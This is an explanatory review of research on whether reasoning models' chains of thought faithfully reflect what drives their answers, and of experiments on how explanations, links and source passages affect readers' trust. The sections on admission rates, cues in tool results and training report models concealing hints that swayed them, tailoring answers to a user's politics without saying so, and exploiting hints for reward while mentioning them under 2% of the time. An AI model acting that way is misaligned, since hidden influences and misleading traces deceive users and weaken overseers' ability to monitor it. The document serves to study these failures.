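In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the model's written reasoning. They tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer with most of its reasoning missing, the missing sentences probably didn't determine that answer.

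In another test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the trace.

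How much the model relied on its reasoning trace varied between tasks. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without a trace, so it had little need for one. Replacing the trace with rows of dots made the model no more accurate than having no trace, which suggests that the words mattered and not just the extra computation. But the model had probably never seen such rows in training and may not have been able to use them.

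Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks, and concluded that their reasoning was less faithful. For this comparison they used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, so their answers match for reasons unrelated to the trace. When the researchers corrected for this, the measure closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Part of that fit comes from the correction itself, which divides by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. An accurate model seldom does, because it follows the right answer to its new letter.

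A model that doesn't need its reasoning trace to reach an answer can still describe its reasons accurately there, as a mathematician can explain a result she knows by heart. Tests of whether the trace influenced the answer therefore measure only part of its faithfulness.

### Admission rates in reasoning models

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the planted-cue test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, it used six kinds of hint and found admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

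Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and 498 questions, most of them at university level or above. The overall admission rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. The table covers the five hints that added text to the question. Young tried each one 5,976 times.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Admission rate |
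|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

These rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the traces are judged. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second scoring method, which counted a trace as an admission if it contained certain phrases, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A trace can easily mention the professor without acknowledging that her opinion determined the answer.

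Many readers see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, only 28.6% of final answers mentioned the hint, compared with 87.5% of reasoning traces. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were zero and 93%. Young regards the difference as suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Cues in emails and documents

Assistants that read a user's files can pick up cues there too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a cue to the user's politics, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which it has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result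 of a tool call, such as a search of the user's inbox.

The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue. All 15 models met it less often when the cue came from a tool and when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often an answer matched the preference without such a statement:

unacknowledged matches = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

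This corresponds to the last row of the table for models A and B. For every model, unacknowledged matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages. When the raw material came from a tool, unacknowledged matches made up about a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Pro's counted answers.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. Answers matched the cue in 43–58% of the cases counted, and a model picking at random between each topic's two sides would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The difference between tool results and user messages is better supported, because the cue's wording was identical in both.

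In practice, a model often does the checking. GPT-5.6 Luna scored transcripts for signs of tailoring, and it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing it the trace as well as the final answer improved this by only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

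### An omission is not a false statement

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-cue tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Suppose a manager tells an employee which supplier to recommend. The employee writes a report that lists the supplier's real advantages, and a committee reads it and agrees. Every reason in the report may be true and may have swayed the committee, but the report is incomplete because it leaves out why the employee went looking for those reasons.

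One study tested whether a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a hint can still make the hinted answer more likely. It combined questions and traces from different runs and recorded the probability of the hinted answer.

| Hint in the question? | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No | Written with the hint, but doesn't mention it | 35% |

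The hint raises the probability by 20 points directly. The trace raises it by 25 points even with the hint removed, so the trace must have carried some of the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of effect for the professor hint in all three of their main models, on all three sets of questions.

Such a trace plays some part in producing the answer. But a reader who sees a one-sided argument and doesn't know about the hint will still misjudge how the model would answer without the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in the trace, which could show whether a hint slants the argument from the start or gradually.

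Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that the single traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But more traces raise this chance in any case. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Readers normally see only one trace, which would omit the hint 90% of the time.

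Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of their other checks on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The difference that Lanham and colleagues found between algebra and school science also appears in newer models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal signals, and applied it at each point in the reasoning trace. A separate model read the trace up to the same point and reported which final answer, if any, the text had reached.

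On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal signals and its text moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate. The mismatch between the two rates for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the hard questions also came after it had settled on an answer.

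Stopping the models once the probe predicted their answer with high confidence cut the text they generated by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning after that point "performative". Some of it may have been checking, which is useful even when the answer stays the same.

They also found that changes of course, such as backtracking or an "aha", occurred almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This is evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' view that readers can learn nothing from an "aha". The evidence applies only to whole traces, because results were inconsistent on whether the "aha" came at the same moment as the shift.

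### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs, and that even removing a comma can change it. An answer that changes in a planted-cue test might therefore have changed without the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, but used settings meant to keep the answers stable.

The problem is larger for hints that change fewer answers. If 2% of answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance, chance would account for about 4% of the switches after the hint about an unauthorised answer key, but 18% of those after the hint about an earlier conversation. Excluding these chance switches would raise the admission rate for the earlier-conversation hint from 35.5% to no more than about 44%, so this much chance switching can't explain why the rate is so low. Gema and colleagues used a better design,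 running every case three times and comparing each run with a matching run that had no cue.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The explanation may then describe a decision the model wouldn't otherwise have made. This is a problem for comparisons between runs with and without reasoning, including Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. It matters less for current reasoning models, which normally write a trace, so the test examines the process users rely on.

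They also object to tests that delete the words an explanation listed as important. The model may still give the same answer using what it learned in training. But they accept that this can itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, since the model didn't need the words listed as important.

Mayne and colleagues argue that tests which depend on misleading a model, or on catching its mistakes, have less to measure as models improve. They call this the vanishing signal problem. If a hint changes only 10 answers in 1,000, and five of those 10 traces acknowledge the hint, the true rate of acknowledgement could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their alternative measure, normalised simulatability gain, doesn't require the model to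 make mistakes.

In early 2026, hints still changed 20–45% of answers in Young's test of open models, depending on the model. Preference cues may also remain useful for longer. A question about refugee policy has no answer key, so a more capable model may still be swayed by the user's politics. The objection is harder to answer for the leading commercial models, which neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested.

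### Whether training changes the picture

Training a model to reason seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, and suggests that training them with rule-based rewards may be the cause. But in Anthropic's study, according to Young, training that rewarded only the final outcome modestly increased how often models admitted using hints, then stopped helping. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

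More reasoning on each question does not reliably help either. Gema and colleagues found that raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high cut unacknowledged matches by 5 to 12 percentage points, but a similar increase had no clear effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also found that instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models acknowledged cues in user messages less often in their traces.

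Developers can also reward faithful traces directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, and writes a trace.
2. A second model reads the trace and predicts what the first would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence accurately, and the researchers keep a version that leads to a correct prediction.
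4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

A model can't succeed by attributing every answer to the cue, because doing so when the cue had no influence also leads to a wrong prediction. The method rewards traces that disclose when the model has deferred to a professor, but it doesn't stop the model from deferring.

Training the model made a monitor that read its traces much better at telling which answers a cue had changed. The monitor's score, which combines the share of influenced answers it caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared, rose by about 35 points. Hase and Potts got smaller gains from describing the test to the model or asking it to reason for longer.

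The improvement was much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, where training raised the accuracy of the second model's predictions by only about two points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an option. A model that had learned to disclose that a professor favoured B did not become more faithful when the professor ruled B out.

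## Whether readers judge answers better or only believe them more

When a reasoning trace shows that a professor influenced the model's answer, the reader learns something true about the model but may still not know whether the professor was right. Experiments with readers mostly test discrimination rather than faithfulness, by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without added citations, explanations or context.

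### Links and explanations on trivia questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a made-up assistant called Theta. The questions came from children's books of strange facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. (About 48% do.)

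Theta was right half the time, though the participants didn't know this. Each participant saw one right answer and one wrong answer in each of four forms: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, and with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

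| What came with the answer | Readers correct when the AI was right | Readers correct when the AI was wrong | Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | +3.0 points |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

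Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these two effects, and conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and this difference was significant (p = 0.002). Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw links without an explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

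### How often people opened the links

Participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. Participants opened links slightly less often when there was also an explanation (24% versus 28%), but the difference could be due to chance.

| When the AI was wrong | Readers correct |
|---|---|
| No links shown | 19.5% |
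| Links shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 37.0% |

By simple arithmetic, a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a link. Opening links may not have caused that improvement, because people who open them may be more careful to begin with. The rest came from cases in which people opened nothing, so it is hard to explain as checking, and it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

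When Theta was wrong and participants opened a link, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have closed the linked page before finding the relevant fact, since people who opened links spent only about a minute longer on the question than those who didn't.

Links were persuasive too. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no links. If a product attached links to every answer, its users would lose that reason to reject one.

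All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Audits of working systems have found that many cited pages don't support the claim, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Readers learn little from opening an irrelevant page, and those who never open it may be just as reassured as they would be by a good link. Kim and colleagues suggest that bad links could do harm by making answers look more trustworthy, but their experiment didn't include any.

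How often people check sources also depends on the setting. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people over video as they used ChatGPT and talked through what they were doing. They checked sources 64% of the time when they had them. However, the researchers had suggested asking for sources as a way to test an answer, and people may be more diligent when watched. The participants in the main experiment, who worked alone for a fixed fee, are probably closer to ordinary users.

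### How accurate the AI has to be

Adding an explanation to the links made readers more accurate when Theta was right (79.9% against 73.4%) and less accurate when it was wrong (23.1% against 31.8%). Whether the explanation helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, then:

change in readers' accuracy = 6.5*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*)

The change is positive when *p* is greater than 8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7), or about 57%. Below that, readers do better with links alone. The comparison between links and a bare answer has no such threshold, because links improved accuracy in both cases.

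The 57% threshold is a rough estimate. Each of the four accuracy rates comes from 308 responses, so the 6.5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly seven points, and the true threshold could be much higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, but regular users of a reliable assistant would probably learn to accept more.

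Many assistants are right far more than 57% of the time on simple factual questions, and this higher accuracy seems to favour including an explanation. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would make readers correct 74% of the time with both additions and 69% with links alone. But a reader who accepted all its answers would be correct 90% of the time, so this comparison can't show whether readers are judging well.

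Overall accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with the dose of a drug. The loss in the formula is then five times as large, and the threshold becomes:

(5 × 8.7) / (6.5 + 5 × 8.7) = 87%

A medical service could reasonably leave out explanations that would be worth including in a quiz app.

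### Exam problems that readers couldn't check

Readers can check a claim about Brazil's population by following a link, but few could check the answer to a hard integral, even with a textbook. Palod and colleagues studied answers that are hard to check, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but usually couldn't solve it.

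Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition, which was the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification that argued for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the justification and the arguments after seeing the answer.

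| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

These figures don't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusions that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, as we would expect if the trace informed them.

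Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The paper says that only people who saw the two-sided arguments both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but people who saw the summary did too. It also says that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was 47% with the answer alone and between 41% and 44% with every kind of explanation.

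The significance tests don't resolve the matter, because they compare each group only with the group that saw two-sided arguments. They therefore don't test the claim that traces and one-sided justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The two-sided group judged more accurately than the answer-only group (p = 0.032), but this is weak evidence because it is one of 15 comparisons in the table. A simpler calculation in the same appendix gives an advantage of 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

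The trace group and the two-sided group were both about 60% accurate, so any evidence from this experiment that two-sided arguments help is nearly as strong for traces. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment may not show that either helps.

Palod and colleagues also divided the responses by whether people thought they could solve the problem. The responses where people said they could not are closest to the real case of someone who has to depend on the explanation. In those responses, people judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided justification, 57% with two-sided arguments and 59% with the trace. The number of responses is small, but the results don't support the idea that traces are especially dangerous for readers who can't check the answer.

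These readers still differed from ordinary chatbot users. They had studied the subjects at school, they knew that every judgement affected their pay, and half of the answers they judged were wrong. Someone with less background might not understand a page of calculus and might see it only as a sign of effort.

### Arguments on both sides

The strongest evidence for two-sided arguments comes from comparing them with one-sided justifications, since the same model wrote both. When the explanation also argued against the answer, readers accepted 47% of wrong answers instead of 58%, and 68% of right answers instead of 74%. In the main analysis, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided justifications (p = 0.017), although by the simpler method this difference too could be zero.

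If those rates are right, two-sided arguments help readers more than one-sided ones only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. The calculation is the same as for links, with a gain of 11.1 points on wrong answers and a loss of 6.3 on right ones. With a more accurate AI, the extra doubt causes more mistakes than it prevents, though two-sided arguments may still be better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

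The arguments against an answer may also contain no evidence against it. In one problem from the experiment, the model evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, or that the result would be different if one step came out as −1 instead of 1, but neither mistake was in the solution. An objection like this can be made to any calculation, and it makes readers warier without helping them find an error.

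The prompt had the second model give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, whatever the model's assessment of the answer. A model that had found a real mistake could have pointed to the line where it occurred, but the prompt didn't call for that. A better test would have the second model look for errors and report when it found none, so that the strength of the case against an answer depended on the answer's quality.

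### Passages compared with an AI's explanation

Much practical checking is easier than solving an integral. A researcher or a lawyer may have a model extract facts from documents, then check the results for mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task like this, with 15 extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had instructed a model to write plausible errors. One error placed a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

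One group of 54 could consult the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the extracted fact, and the last saw an AI's explanation of the fact without the article. The paper reports how often people accepted the facts and how often they judged them correctly. If exactly 30% were wrong, the acceptance rate for wrong facts follows from these two numbers:

wrong facts accepted = (overall acceptance − overall accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

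| What people could consult | Time per fact | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People with the AI explanation missed about three times as many errors as people with the passages, but made up for it by accepting nearly all the correct facts. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, people with the explanation would have judged correctly 92% of the time, compared with 89% for people with the whole article and 84% for people with the passages.

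The explanation mainly made people readier to accept answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was nearly the same in all three groups: *d*′, which corrects for leniency, was about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed more, at 65 points for the article and the passages and 39 points for the explanation, but that gap also depends on how lenient people are.

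The experiment tested AI explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it objected to some wrong answers instead. Participants had no article to compare the explanation with, and those who thought it was an independent check had good reason to believe it.

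The passages worked well partly because the task was easy. Someone who reads three paragraphs about a study in Scotland will quickly notice that "Alberta, Canada" is wrong. When the answer is a list or summary, such as all the threats an animal faces, three paragraphs may leave out something the answer correctly includes. People with passages accepted fewer of these complex answers than people with the whole article, and Irons and colleagues suspect they rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. On these answers, the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the group with the whole article. On simple facts such as locations, accuracy was about the same in every group.

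People who read explanations also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 in the other groups, even though its answers were the same. They may have accepted more of the AI's answers and concluded that it must be reliable. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article.

### PaperTrail

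An interface could make checking even easier by comparing every claim in an answer with the sources and marking the unsupported ones. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for questions about scientific papers. The system splits both the papers and the model's answer into single claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer the papers don't support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

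Twenty-six scientists and engineers from NASA tested PaperTrail. Each had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that an AI had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and then did a second task of the same length. They used PaperTrail for one task and, for the other, an ordinary interface that displayed the source text when they clicked a sentence.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how far people relied on the draft by how little of it they changed:

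reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The count ignores very common words, such as "the", and changes of word ending.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |

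People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but did not change more of its draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that rewriting was too much work in the time available. Participants liked the idea of seeing the claims broken down but found the extra material cluttered the screen. They may also have had less time to edit because they spent more of it looking at claims.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of judgement. Deleting one false sentence could be the best possible edit to a draft, yet the reliance score would stay close to 1. Someone who polished the style throughout but missed the false sentence would get a lower score. The researchers chose the measure to find out whether people engaged with the text, not whether they corrected it, so it doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone find a mistake.

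Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since it could make people reject sound claims. The sample was also small, and the researchers excluded another 12 people who finished the study but had rushed, typed gibberish or had trouble with a slow system. Unpaid volunteers in a busy organisation may have skipped work they would do for a paper with their own name on it. Still, the change in trust didn't lead to a measurable change in what people did, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only what people report.

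### Stated uncertainty and unfaithful explanations

A simpler way to make readers careful is to have the model express doubt. Irons and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people trust an AI less and answer more accurately. Kim and colleagues report that in one earlier study of such phrases in AI search, people rarely clicked on the source links. Expressions of doubt may therefore help even readers who don't check sources, if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

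A warning that appears equally often beside right and wrong answers can only make people more cautious in general. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of discouraging reliance on AI advice. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, these reduced overreliance but didn't make reliance more appropriate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found something similar with an older kind of AI. Showing its confidence brought people's trust closer to its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because a person who sees two answers with the same confidence score still can't tell which is wrong.

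Readers also seem unable to recognise an unfaithful explanation. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw one response at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, participants rated whether the added text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the actual reasoning trace lowest and the one-sided justification highest, although a different model had written that justification without seeing how DeepSeek R1 solved the problem.

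| Addition | Responses rating it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|
| One-sided justification | 83.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% |

This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against letting people grade faithfulness. People seem to have rated how easy the text was to follow, and the short, tidy justification was easier to follow than the long, repetitive trace.

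Many people think these additions show how the AI produced its answer. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's explanations described its own process to some degree, especially when they included numbered steps or sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea outright. One participant took a citation to mean that the information had come from that source, which is not true of post-rationalised citations.

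### What could warn a reader

The experiments' results on explanations seem to conflict. In the Irons experiment, explanations mostly persuaded readers, while on the exam problems every kind of explanation came with a wider gap between how readers judged right and wrong answers. The difference makes more sense if we consider what a reader could have noticed when the answer was wrong.

On the animal facts, a wrong answer came with a fluent paragraph that usually defended it, and readers could not consult the article that would have exposed the error. People given passages had the contrary evidence in front of them and took only eight seconds longer per fact. On the trivia questions, contrary evidence was available, but checking it took a click and about another minute, and most people chose not to. The PaperTrail result also fits this pattern, because the system showed the contrary evidence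 on the screen but acting on it meant rewriting a technical draft.

People couldn't solve the exam problems themselves, but they could sometimes tell from the explanation that the model's answer was wrong. They accepted 36% of answers when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful, compared with 87% when they found it helpful. The published percentages imply that about two-thirds of the answers they rejected after an unhelpful trace were wrong.

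Kim and colleagues found the same kind of signal in their trivia experiment. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). With no explanation they accepted 73%, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

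The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the contradictions occurred by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. It also suggests that ordinary readers often miss contradictions. The two population figures were in the same short paragraph as the claim they refuted, and across the three contradictory explanations, most people still agreed with the answer.

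Training can remove this kind of warning, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task. This is less of a risk with passages and links, because the model that wrote the answer didn't write the page. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions in explanations, but they haven't tested whether readers would then reject more wrong answers.
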